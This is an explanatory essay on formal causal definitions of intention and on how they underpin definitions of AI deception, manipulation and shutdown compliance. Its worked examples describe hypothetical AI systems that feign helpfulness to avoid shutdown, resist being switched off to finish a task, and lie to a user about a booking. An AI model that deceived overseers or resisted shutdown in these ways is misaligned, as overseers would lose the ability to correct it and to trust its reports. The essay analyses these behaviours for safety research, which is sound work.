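# Defining AI deception, manipulation and shutdown compliance from one counterfactual concept of intention

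## Why several definitions might share one concept of intention

Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, try to define deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown exactly. A developer who wants to train deception out of a system, or an auditor who wants to check for it, has to know what counts as deception. Some of the proposed definitions use causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what, with equations attached. Researchers have also used these models to write a test for intention, which separates the effects an agent acted to bring about from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed. If deceiving, manipulating and resisting shutdown all involve intention, one test could serve in all three definitions.

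### The ordinary concepts

A woman who gives a stranger wrong directions because she misremembers the street has misled him by accident. If she had known the way and wanted him lost, she would have deceived him, though her words and his false belief could be the same. *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, a conceptual map of these terms for ethics, describes deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and distinguishes it from misleading.

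The two cases also differ in what she knows, and some researchers consider this the important difference. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on "scheming" in AI systems, an agent deceives only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. But knowing the truth does not seem to be enough. A doctor tells a colleague, within a patient's hearing, that a test came back negative, knowing that the patient will mistake this for bad news. Few people would say that she deceived him, since she was trying to inform her colleague.

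Manipulation differs from influence in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has run out of reasons to offer and will not use force, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option or make her feel guilty about hers. If Irving were merely in a good mood, and his mood lifted Tonya's and led her to change her plan, he would have influenced her without manipulating her.

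Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort notions of AI manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They use intent to distinguish a system that influences people incidentally, such as by random chance, from one whose influence is part of a systematic pattern aimed at some result. They cannot use incentives to make this distinction, because a system might have an incentive to influence its users but never learn how, for lack of data or training. A system with random initial parameters could also, with tiny probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way.

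Definitions of manipulation differ on how much intention it requires. Carroll and colleagues cite one that requires influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly", and another that requires only pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that people can manipulate unintentionally, by being negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Even on that account, the wrong lies in the manipulator's grounds for choosing a means of influence, so the effect on the victim is not enough to establish manipulation.

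A machine resists shutdown if it jams its own switch in order to keep working, but not if it fails to stop because the switch has rusted. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate resistance from failure in their formal model by using one variable for the AI's decision to obey and another for the shutdown itself. An AI that decides to obey might still not shut down completely, because other programs it created earlier keep running. A failure to stop can also come from confusion. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind traced one reported case of shutdown resistance to a misreading of which goal had priority.

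The best-known informal standard in this area is corrigibility, which means accepting correction from human overseers. Soares and co-authors set it out in 2015, and one of their criteria is that the system must not "attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Carey and Everitt highlight the word "attempt". Because an attempt depends on what an agent is trying to do, they conclude that formalising corrigibility directly would probably require a formal account of intent.

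### The case for one definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) claims that intention underlies agency, deception, manipulation, harm, responsibility and blame. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues) makes the slightly more cautious claim that people usually take harm, manipulation and deception to be intentional. The cautious claim is safer because some philosophers think manipulation can be unintentional.

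Researchers without a definition of intention have to leave it out or describe it indirectly. Ward and colleagues cite a paper on manipulation that describes a system that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", a phrase whose meaning they find unclear, and a paper on lying in language models that leaves intent out of its definition because nobody had clearly defined intention for such models. A test that an observer could apply to behaviour would let both definitions refer to intention directly. Sharing one concept would also keep the definitions consistent. If deception and manipulation were defined using different notions of intending, the same act on the same facts could count as deliberate under one and accidental under the other, and an argument over what a system had done would become partly an argument over what "intend" means.

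The idea that these definitions share one concept of intention is still partly a proposal. Carey and Everitt say that corrigibility probably needs a formal account of intent, but they define shutdown compliance without one because they consider a behavioural definition easier to test. *AI Deception* (2025) calls whether deception requires intention the central debate over how to define it. The paper defines deception by its causal effects, but grants that analyses of intention remain essential where a system's adversarial goals are explicit or its reasoning traces suggest strategic manipulation.

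### The shutdown game

To apply a test for intention one needs a model of the agent's choice. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, built a small one, the shutdown game, by adapting a signalling game of Cho and Kreps. (In a signalling game one player knows something that the other has to guess from the first player's behaviour.)

An AI is either aligned with a human's preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal chance, and it observes which. It then helps (D = 1) or does not help (D = −1). The human sees D but never sees V, and either lets the AI run (T = 1) or shuts it down (T = −1). The payoffs are:

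- AI's utility = V·D + 10·T
- Human's utility = V·T

The first formula has two parts. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and the reverse is true for an unaligned AI. Either type also gains 10 if it keeps running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. The human gains 1 for running an aligned AI or stopping an unaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise. Help matters to the human only as evidence about V, which is odd if one takes the story literally.

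A causal graph shows the same situation as variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means direct influence and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. V is a chance variable, D and T are decision variables, and the two payoffs are utility variables. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides, so there is an arrow from V to D and one from D to T. The human's difficulty is that there is no arrow from V to T, so they must choose T without observing V.

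Ward and colleagues model intention with a structural causal influence model. It consists of a graph of this kind and a function for every variable except the decisions. Each function computes its variable from the variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from random inputs outside the graph. With several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, the model becomes a structural causal game. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli attach the probabilities directly to V, but their numbers would be the same if a coin toss outside the graph determined V.

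A setting is one assignment of values to all the random inputs. The shutdown game has two settings, because the only random input is a coin that makes the AI either aligned or unaligned. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for each thing it may observe. The AI can observe two things and has two actions for each, so it has four policies. The setting and both players' policies together determine everything else in the game. For example, if the AI is unaligned and always helps, and the human runs any AI that helps, then D = 1 and T = 1, the AI gets −1 + 10 = 9, and the human gets −1.

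Expected utility is the average of these payoffs over the settings, weighted by each setting's probability. Suppose the human follows the rule T = D, running the AI if it helps and shutting it down if it does not. The AI's four policies then give the following results.

| AI's policy | AI's utility if aligned | AI's utility if unaligned | AI's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
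| Help only when aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 | 1 |
| Help only when unaligned | −11 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Never help | −11 | −9 | −10 | 0 |

Always helping is the AI's best policy. It differs from the second-best policy only when the AI is unaligned. In that case, helping loses the AI 2 units (it gets −1 for its conduct instead of +1) but gains it 20 by keeping it on. The human would prefer the AI to help only when it is aligned, because its behaviour would then reveal its type.

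Always helping and the rule T = D form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The table shows that the AI can't gain by switching. The human would do equally well by switching, because when every AI helps, helping gives the human no information, and running the AI and shutting it down both average 0. In another equilibrium, the AI never helps and the human shuts down any AI that does. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that games of this sort often have many equilibria, and they analyse the one in which the AI always helps.

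In that equilibrium, the unaligned AI seems to help and hide its type in order to stay on. An aligned AI would help even if nobody could switch it off. The payoff table doesn't show these purposes, so a test for intention has to infer them from what would happen if some part of the model were different.

An intervention is a change from outside the model that replaces the function or rule determining a variable and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose a fault shuts the AI down whatever the human chooses, so that T = −1 in both settings. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, distinguish interventions that agents can adapt their policies to from those they cannot. An AI that doesn't know about the fault cannot adapt to it, so it goes on helping and averages −10. An AI that learns of the fault before choosing a policy has no reason to win the human over,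 so it helps only when aligned and averages −9.

Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already happened. An unaligned AI helped, and the human let it run. What if it had not helped? To answer this, we keep the setting, change D to −1 and recompute everything downstream. The human now shuts the AI down, and its utility is −9 instead of 9. This works only because the functions are deterministic once the setting is fixed. Hammond and colleagues concede that such exact relationships are often hard to determine in practice. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a review of models that combine causality with game theory, leaves out the counterfactual work on games because its practical utility is "under scrutiny". This choice of scope doesn't refute that work, but the test for intention depends on it.

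### When the shared test errs

Side effects and overdetermined outcomes are hard cases for any test of intention. A side effect is an outcome that an agent causes, and may foresee, but that is not part of its reason for acting. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. An outcome is overdetermined when it would have happened even without the agent's act, because another sufficient cause was present or in reserve. For example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his if she does not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss this case in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

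If the definitions of deception, manipulation and shutdown compliance share one test for intention, a mistake in that test could affect all three. A system might wrongly count as deceiving, manipulating and resisting shutdown, or as doing none of these. With separate notions of intention, an act that the definition of deception missed might still count as manipulation. Fixing the shared test would also affect all three definitions. How much damage a mistake does depends on what else each definition requires, since a condition about belief, harm or obedience might catch some of what the intention test misses.

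## The counterfactual test for intention, step by step

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed their test as part of a theory of moral responsibility. They start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Bob would not have burned down his garage if the fire had no effect on the insurance payment, so he intended to get the money. He would still have burned it down if the fire had no effect on Alice's car, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

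To work out what an agent would have done, the test assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent is described by the causal models and settings it considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and the utility it attaches to each outcome. There is some evidence that people also think about utilities. In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and others, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, and more respondents approved when this would save more people. But the respondents were judging what is permissible, so the results support a test for intention only indirectly.

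An agent can also fail to intend the act itself. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an act only if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to be better. Louis thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him. He therefore did not intend to run the pedestrian over, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by doing so.

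### Affecting a variable and bringing about a value

The simple idea gives the wrong answer when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Suppose Rufus and Sibella are having lunch together, and a bomber gains 50 units of utility for each of their deaths, ignoring the risk of jail. If the bomb could not affect one of them, he would still plant it to kill the other. The simple idea therefore implies that he intends neither death.

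It also does not distinguish between the possible results of an act. A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if surgery had no effect on whether the patient lived. This shows that the effect on the patient's survival mattered to the doctor, but it does not show whether the doctor intended the patient to live or die.

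Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention in two stages. The first covers intending to affect a variable, which later authors call "intention to influence". The test compares the agent's actual act with an alternative, supposing that the variable would have the same value under the alternative as under the actual act. If the alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent's reason for acting was its effect on that variable.

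The bomber gets 100 by planting the bomb. If Rufus would die anyway, not planting it gets him only 50, so Rufus's death was not his whole reason. If Rufus and Sibella would both die anyway, not planting it gets him 100, the same as planting it. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set that passes this test and no smaller part of the set does. The bomber intends to affect whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies, because he loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both would die anyway.

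The minimality condition requires that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Suppose instead that the bomber gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. Guaranteeing both deaths would still remove his reason to plant the bomb, but so would guaranteeing Rufus's death alone, so the minimality condition excludes Sibella's. Without this condition, a set that passed the test would still pass with any side effect added to it.

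The second stage defines what it means to intend to bring about a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable, consider the value a possible result of its act, and expect no other possible value to be better for the agent. The doctor considers both survival and death possible and prefers survival, so the doctor intends to save the patient.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that this fits ordinary English best when an act's effects are nearly certain. If someone buys a lottery ticket, it is more natural to say that she hopes to win the jackpot than that she intends to. The same is true of a doctor who thinks an operation has a 30% chance of bringing complete remission. They add that people may hope for any reasonably good outcome, such as ten years of remission, not just the best one.

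### One outcome, several outcomes, particular settings

Ward and colleagues keep the method of holding variables at the values that the actual act would give them. But they look for the specific outcomes that gave the agent its reason to act, rather than asking which value is best. They develop their definition in three versions.

In the first version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends them to grow.

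This version already distinguishes the intended results of an operation from the unintended ones. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it. The robot does not intend the patient's death, because guaranteeing death without surgery would not make withholding surgery as good as operating. If the patient survives, the robot intended that, because guaranteeing survival without surgery would make the operation pointless.

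The second version deals with joint reasons. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about.

Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7. Donating would lose her 3 if it brought only one benefit, but it brings all three, so she gains 5. If the charity's work would get done anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, less than the 5 she gains by donating. So by the first version she does not intend to help people, and the same calculation applies to her reputation and her tax deduction. But if any two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would no longer have a reason to donate.

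In the second version, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set that would jointly make another action just as good, and no smaller part of the set would. With these numbers, any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. The newsletter adds nothing to any pair, so she does not intend to receive it.

The third version adds particular settings. A spy in an enemy navy signals to a submarine, hoping to send it into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. Sometimes the signal gets lost and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

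Suppose the signal arrives three-quarters of the time, and when it doesn't arrive, the submarine picks the mined direction half the time. By signalling the mined direction, the spy gets the submarine into the mines with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If he signalled the safe direction, the probability would be only 1/8. But if the submarine were guaranteed to sail into the mines whenever the signal arrived, whichever direction he signalled, the probability with the safe signal would also be 7/8, and the spy would have no reason to prefer his actual signal.

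Extending the guarantee to the settings where his signal is lost would change nothing, because the signal does not affect where the submarine goes in them. Those settings are superfluous, like Alice's newsletter, so Ward and colleagues require the set of settings to be minimal as well as the set of outcomes.

### The full definition

The formal definition compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative, the reference policy π̂. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a given setting if one can choose a set of variables Y that includes it, and some settings for each variable in Y, so that:

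- Expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, to the value π gives it there

The given setting must be among those chosen for its variable. The choice must also meet the minimality condition, which means that removing any variable from Y, or any setting from a variable's list, would make the inequality fail.

The left side needs no guarantee, because π produces those values anyway. The guarantee gives π̂ the same values without requiring the agent to follow π. If π̂ then does as well as π or better, the agent had no reason to choose π over π̂ except to get those values.

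The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so hitting the pedestrian does not cause his uncle's death. Ward and colleagues therefore reach the same verdict on Louis as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. They also give a version of the test that relies only on a system's behavior.

To fix a variable only in some settings, Ward and colleagues use what they call a contextual intervention, which replaces the variable's function in those settings and leaves it unchanged in the others. An ordinary intervention replaces the function in every setting. In the spy's case, the contextual intervention keeps the submarine on its course to the mines if the signal arrives, and otherwise lets it choose at random as before.

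Each variable can have its own list of settings. Alice might get her tax deduction only if she earns enough this year, and her friends' approval only if they hear about the donation. The guarantee would then apply to each benefit in the settings where her donation brings it about.

A contextual intervention can make a variable depend on random inputs that had no influence on it before. This may be impossible in practice. For example, nobody could guarantee the submarine's course only when the minefield lies to the east without knowing where the minefield is. But the guarantee is only used to compare two policies, so no person or machine in the model has to be able to carry it out.

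Checking the minimality condition can take a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that, in the worst case, checking whether an agent intended to bring about an outcome belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP problems. They expect real cases to be easier, because an agent's utility usually depends on only a few outcomes. The search is larger if it also has to choose settings, since 20 settings have over a million possible subsets for a single variable.

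### Staying on in the shutdown game

When Ward and colleagues introduced the shutdown game, they analysed it without a test for intention. The test is easy to apply if the human follows the rule of running the AI only if it helps (T = D). T then works like a chance variable that copies D, and the AI's policy is the only choice left to analyse.

The AI always helps, which earns it 10 on average. The reference policy is to help only when aligned, which would earn it 1. Suppose the human were guaranteed to let the AI run (T = 1) when it is unaligned. An unaligned AI following the reference policy would then not help, would gain 1 for acting as it prefers, and would still gain 10 for staying on.

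| AI's policy | Utility if aligned | Utility if unaligned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Help only when aligned | 11 | −9 | 1 |
| Help only when aligned, with T = 1 guaranteed if unaligned | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The reference policy now earns 11, which is at least 10, so the inequality holds. Without the guarantee it earns only 1, so the guarantee is needed. When the AI is unaligned, it therefore intends to avoid shutdown by helping.

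When the AI is aligned, it helps and stays on under either policy. Guaranteeing T = 1 in that setting as well is unnecessary, so relative to this reference policy, avoiding shutdown is not why an aligned AI helps. A different reference policy can change this result.

The human loses 1 by running an unaligned AI. If that loss were guaranteed, instead of the AI staying on, the reference policy would still earn the AI only 1, because the AI's utility does not depend on the human's. The AI causes the human's loss but does not intend it.

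Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply the same reasoning to a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. It gains 2 if the other side does not attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The other side sees the signaller's action but not its type, and attacks only if the signaller retreats.

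Always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, earns 2.8, because a weak signaller that retreats gets attacked. If the other side never attacked, the honest policy would earn 3, which is more than 2.9, so Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the signaller intends to prevent an attack. They rule out an attack in every setting, but the 2024 definition requires this only when the signaller is weak, since a strong one defends under either policy.

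### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the earlier definition of intending to bring about a value. They illustrate both with a recommender system that chooses what a user watches. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system knows which. It can also show addictive content, which everyone watches. It earns 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. Now suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which earns the system more, say 5. What the system shows doesn't affect how likely they are to fall asleep.

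The system's policy is to show addictive content. It intends to affect what the user does, because its choice of content determines whether a user who is awake watches. Under the earlier definition, the system therefore intends the possible result that is best for it, which is that the user falls asleep, even though it cannot influence whether that happens.

It also implies that the system does not intend users to watch while awake, because that is not the best possible result. But the system shows users addictive content only to get them to watch. The mistake comes from identifying the intended value by how good it is, without asking whether the agent acted to bring it about.

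The 2024 definition avoids both faults. Suppose the reference policy is to show each user the kind of programme they don't like, so that nobody who is awake watches. If users who are awake were guaranteed to watch anyway, this policy would do just as well as showing addictive content, so the system intends them to watch. The guarantee doesn't need to cover the settings in which the user falls asleep, because the system earns 5 in them whatever it shows. In general, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that none of its policies would change, which matters for overdetermined outcomes.

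Showing users what they prefer would also get everyone who is awake to watch. Compared with that policy, the system does not intend users to watch, because the alternative is just as good without any guarantee. This is reasonable if the question is why the system chose addictive content over the programmes users prefer, since getting them to watch was not a reason for that choice.

The earlier definition's clause about the best result remained in use for some years. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, extended the concept of intention to games with several agents but still said that an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. This causes no problem in the war game, because the signaller acts to bring about the outcome that is best for it.

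The newer definition keeps the oddity that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed in the lottery case. If someone buys a ticket only for the chance of winning, then under this definition she intentionally causes her win in the settings where her numbers come up. Ward and colleagues accept that an agent can intend unlikely outcomes, following Hal Ashton, who listed requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms in legal settings. Ashton argues that if unlikely outcomes could not be intended, people could freely commit speculative crimes as long as each was unlikely to succeed.

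### Means and ends

Ashton's list also includes means-end consistency. If an agent intends a final result and has to bring about an intermediate result first, it must intend the intermediate result too. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental goal" for something an agent pursues because it is useful for another goal. A test that counted only final goals as intended would miss a system that resists shutdown to finish a harmless task.

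Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get coffee beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. It values none of these steps in themselves. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each step subtracts 1, so the whole plan yields 7.

The reference policy is for the robot to get the beans and operate the machine without resisting being switched off. If someone then switches it off, it has lost 2 and gets no coffee. But if it were guaranteed to stay on, it would get the coffee and earn 8, which is better than 7. So the robot intends to stay on. A similar comparison shows that it intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If the coffee itself were guaranteed, the robot could do nothing and earn 10, so it also intends to get the coffee.

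The test is less reliable when an agent also values the means for its own sake. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student decides whether to study. Studying has a utility of -1 and leads to good grades, which lead to a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to the student, so the total utility of studying is 19. Most people would say that the student intends to get both the grades and the job.

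If the job were guaranteed, not studying would earn only 10, because the student would still miss the grades. Guaranteeing the grades is enough, because the job then follows and not studying earns 20. Guaranteeing both is more than enough, so the minimality condition excludes the job. The student therefore intends to get good grades but not the job they lead to. The same calculation works under the 2024 definition, because it fixes variables in the same way and also requires the set to be minimal.

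This is consistent with Ashton's requirement, which is only that someone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. But the test can still miss a final goal. Guaranteeing the job leaves the student with a separate reason to study, whereas guaranteeing the coffee removes every reason to carry out the plan, because the steps are worth nothing by themselves.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and assigning the grades' value to that variable. Studying then becomes pointless if both the job and the sense of accomplishment are guaranteed, but not if only one is. The student now intends both, although the only change is in how the modeller describes the situation.

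### Other accounts of intention

Some legal definitions of intention are close to this test. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes two by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. In one, a person acts intending to produce a result if they want it, believe that the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. The counterfactual test could be read as a way to check the last condition, since applying it means working out whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the result had been certain anyway.

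In Duff's other formulation, a person intends the effects without which they would consider their act a failure. Applying it means imagining the act without the outcome, whereas the counterfactual test involves imagining the outcome without the act. The two usually give the same result. Bob would consider his fire a failure if the insurer refused to pay, but not if Alice's car survived. The results may differ for the student, who might well consider studying a failure if it led to good grades but no job. Duff's version would then count the job as intended, though it depends on the student's own idea of failure, which is harder to formalize than a comparison of utilities.

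Computer scientists have also modelled intention with belief-desire-intention frameworks, which represent what an agent believes, wants and is committed to doing. According to Ward and colleagues, these frameworks usually take intention as given, without defining it. A programmer can give such an agent the intention to open a door and work out what it should do next. This is useful for designing an agent, but not for finding out what a trained system intends. Ward and colleagues add that these frameworks are hard to combine with statistical learning.

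Some of this work defines intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a logic that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published in 1990. Roughly, an agent in this logic intends a result if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will produce the result and did not previously intend the opposite. The logic has no utilities and cannot express what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so it cannot state the counterfactual test. But it covers plans that unfold over time, including whether the agent stays committed to them. Ward and colleagues instead treat a plan as a policy that the agent chooses all at once, and leave models with several decisions for later work.

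## How deception, manipulation and shutdown compliance use the test

The counterfactual test determines whether a given agent intends a given outcome. A definition of deception, manipulation or shutdown compliance that uses the test must specify which outcome the agent has to intend and any other conditions the concept requires, such as a false belief.

### Belief as acceptance

Ward and colleagues base their 2023 definition of deception on an account by the philosopher Thomas Carson. On Carson's account, people deceive someone if they intentionally cause that person to have a false belief that they do not hold themselves. The formal version has three conditions. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

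- Intention: the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
- False belief: the target believes the proposition, and it is false.
- Disbelief: the signaller does not believe the proposition.

A proposition is a statement about the values of variables in the model, such as "the AI is aligned" (V = 1).

Ward and colleagues define belief through behaviour, which avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Philosophers distinguish believing a statement from accepting it, where accepting means acting as though one were certain of it. A defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent, and run the case on that basis, without believing it. Ward and colleagues equate belief with acceptance because they think acceptance is what matters between agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour.

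On their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The second requirement excludes irrelevant propositions. For example, the human in the shutdown game would act as they do whether they knew that it was raining in Lima or knew that it was dry, so they have no belief about the weather there.

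To check whether an agent believes a proposition, one compares the actual game with a game in which the agent also observes whether the proposition is true. For the human in the shutdown game, this means adding an arrow from V to T. A human who could see V would run an aligned AI and shut down an unaligned one. In the actual game, the AI always helps and the human runs any AI that helps, so the human always lets it run. The human acts as they would if they knew the AI was aligned, and would act differently if they knew it was not. The human therefore believes the AI is aligned, and this belief is false when the AI is unaligned.

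This is a lot to attribute to someone who knows that half of all AIs are unaligned and that every AI helps. The war game is more natural in this respect, because the target knows that the signaller is strong 90% of the time. Other payoffs make the problem worse. Suppose only one AI in ten is aligned. The human gains 10 by running an aligned AI, loses 1 by running an unaligned one, and gains nothing by shutting one down. Running every AI then gains 0.1 per AI on average, so the human runs them all while thinking that each one is probably unaligned. The human would shut down an AI they knew was unaligned, so the definition implies that they believe each one is aligned. Most people would say that the human is gambling. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may measure deception less precisely than a continuous one.

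### The three conditions in the shutdown game

The previous calculation for the shutdown game already checks the intention condition. If we compare always helping with the honest policy of helping only when aligned, an unaligned AI that always helps intends to stay on by helping, but an aligned one does not.

The disbelief condition concerns what the AI believes about itself. The AI observes whether it is aligned but helps either way. Since it would act the same way if it knew it was unaligned, it does not believe that it is aligned.

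| Condition | AI is aligned | AI is unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: the AI intends to stay on by helping | No | Yes |
| False belief: the human wrongly believes that it is aligned | No, the belief is true | Yes |
| Disbelief: the AI does not believe that it is aligned | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | No | Yes |

The disbelief condition is easier to meet than it looks. By the same reasoning, an unaligned AI does not believe that it is unaligned either, even though it observes this directly. Any agent that acts the same way whatever the facts will meet the condition, even one that sincerely but wrongly takes itself to be aligned, so the verdict on such an agent depends more on whether it had the relevant intention.

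The game's other equilibrium illustrates the intention condition. In it, the AI never helps, and the human would shut down any AI that did. The human still runs every AI, so they have a false belief about the unaligned ones. The AI's behaviour still does not depend on its type, so it meets the disbelief condition.

If the AI never helps, it earns 9 when it is aligned and 11 when it is unaligned, an average of 10. Under the honest policy, an aligned AI would help and get shut down, which would reduce its average to 1. If the human were certain to let an aligned AI run, the AI would average 11 under the honest policy. That guarantee is enough to make the honest policy better than never helping, and it applies only when the AI is aligned. An unaligned AI prefers not to help and wouldn't help under the honest policy either. Compared with that policy, it does not intend to stay on by not helping,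 so it does not deceive the human.

This result depends on the 2024 version of the test, which separates settings, unlike the 2023 paper's notion of intention. The AI never helps because of how this affects T, and staying on is its best outcome, so under the 2023 notion it intends to stay on whatever its type. It would then count as deceiving the human whenever it is unaligned, even though it only declines, openly, to help.

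Sahbane and colleagues restate the intention condition in the newer way, requiring that the signaller intentionally cause the target's decision, compared with a reference policy. They also wrote a program that checks every setting of a game and reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one. This exhaustive search is feasible because their games are tiny, and they expect that larger problems might require sampling the settings instead.

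### The umpire and the submarines

People can cause false beliefs by mistake in two ways, and Ward and colleagues give an example of each. In one, a tennis umpire sees correctly 99% of the time whether a ball is in or out. A ball lands out, but he sees it land in and calls it in, and the player believes him. The umpire acts as though he knows the ball was in, and would have called it out had he known it was out. He therefore believes what he tells the player, so he does not meet the disbelief condition and does not deceive anyone.

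Ward and colleagues say that the umpire intentionally caused the player's false belief. This is plausible if the model contains only what he thinks about this particular ball. But suppose the model also includes the settings in which his eyes mislead him, and he wants players to get correct calls. Then he did not intend the false belief under the 2024 test, because a guarantee that the player would accept this wrong call would give him nothing he wanted, and so he would fail the intention condition too.

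In the other example, one submarine honestly tells another where a minefield is, but noise corrupts the message and the second submarine forms a false belief. The first submarine does not share that belief, so both conditions about belief hold. Only the intention condition can prevent this from counting as deception.

Suppose the minefield is equally likely to be to the east or the west, noise reverses one message in ten, and the signaller gains 1 if the other submarine avoids the mines. Honest signalling earns 0.9 on average. The reference policy, naming the wrong side, earns 0.1 because noise turns one lie in ten into the truth. If the other submarine were guaranteed to take its safe course whenever the message arrived intact, lying would earn 1, more than honest signalling does. The signaller therefore intends the other submarine to avoid the mines in those settings.

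When noise reverses an honest message, the other submarine heads into the mines. Guaranteeing that course as well would reduce the value of lying to 0.9, which still equals the value of honest signalling. But the extra guarantee is unnecessary, so the minimality condition excludes it. The signaller therefore does not intend the fatal course and has not deceived anyone.

Ward and colleagues explain the case differently. They say that the signaller did not intend to cause the false belief, although their intention condition mentions only the target's decision. Both explanations give the same result here because the false belief led to a decision that the signaller did not want. None of the three conditions requires the signaller to intend the false belief or to use it to get the decision.

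### Attempts to deceive

One technical reason to name the decision is that the game models used by Ward and colleagues do not represent beliefs explicitly, as they noted in 2022, so a guarantee has no belief variable to fix. A modeller could add a variable to the shutdown game, between D and T, for whether the human believes the AI is aligned. If the human were guaranteed to believe an unaligned AI is aligned, the honest policy would be at least as good as always helping, so under the test the AI would intend the false belief as well as the decision.

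*Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Apollo adapted this definition partly from Carson's formula as Ward and colleagues use it. It replaced "intentionally" with "in order to accomplish some outcome", which it considers nearly identical in theory but much easier to determine in practice. It also dropped the condition that the deceiver disbelieves the claim, because someone may deceive another person about a claim they think is probably false without being certain.

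In an example from Apollo, a user asks an AI to book a flight to Canada, but the AI books one to Germany and falsely says that there were no flights to Canada. Apollo considers the example underspecified, because it is strategic deception only if the AI chose Germany to further its own goals. The counterfactual test can make the question more precise. The AI made the false statement to get the user to accept the German flight if it would have had no reason to make it had the user been certain to accept that flight anyway.

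By the same standard, someone who lies to many people about unrelated things, with no consistent aim, does not deceive strategically. Neither does a language model that flatters its users only because its training data contained a lot of flattery.

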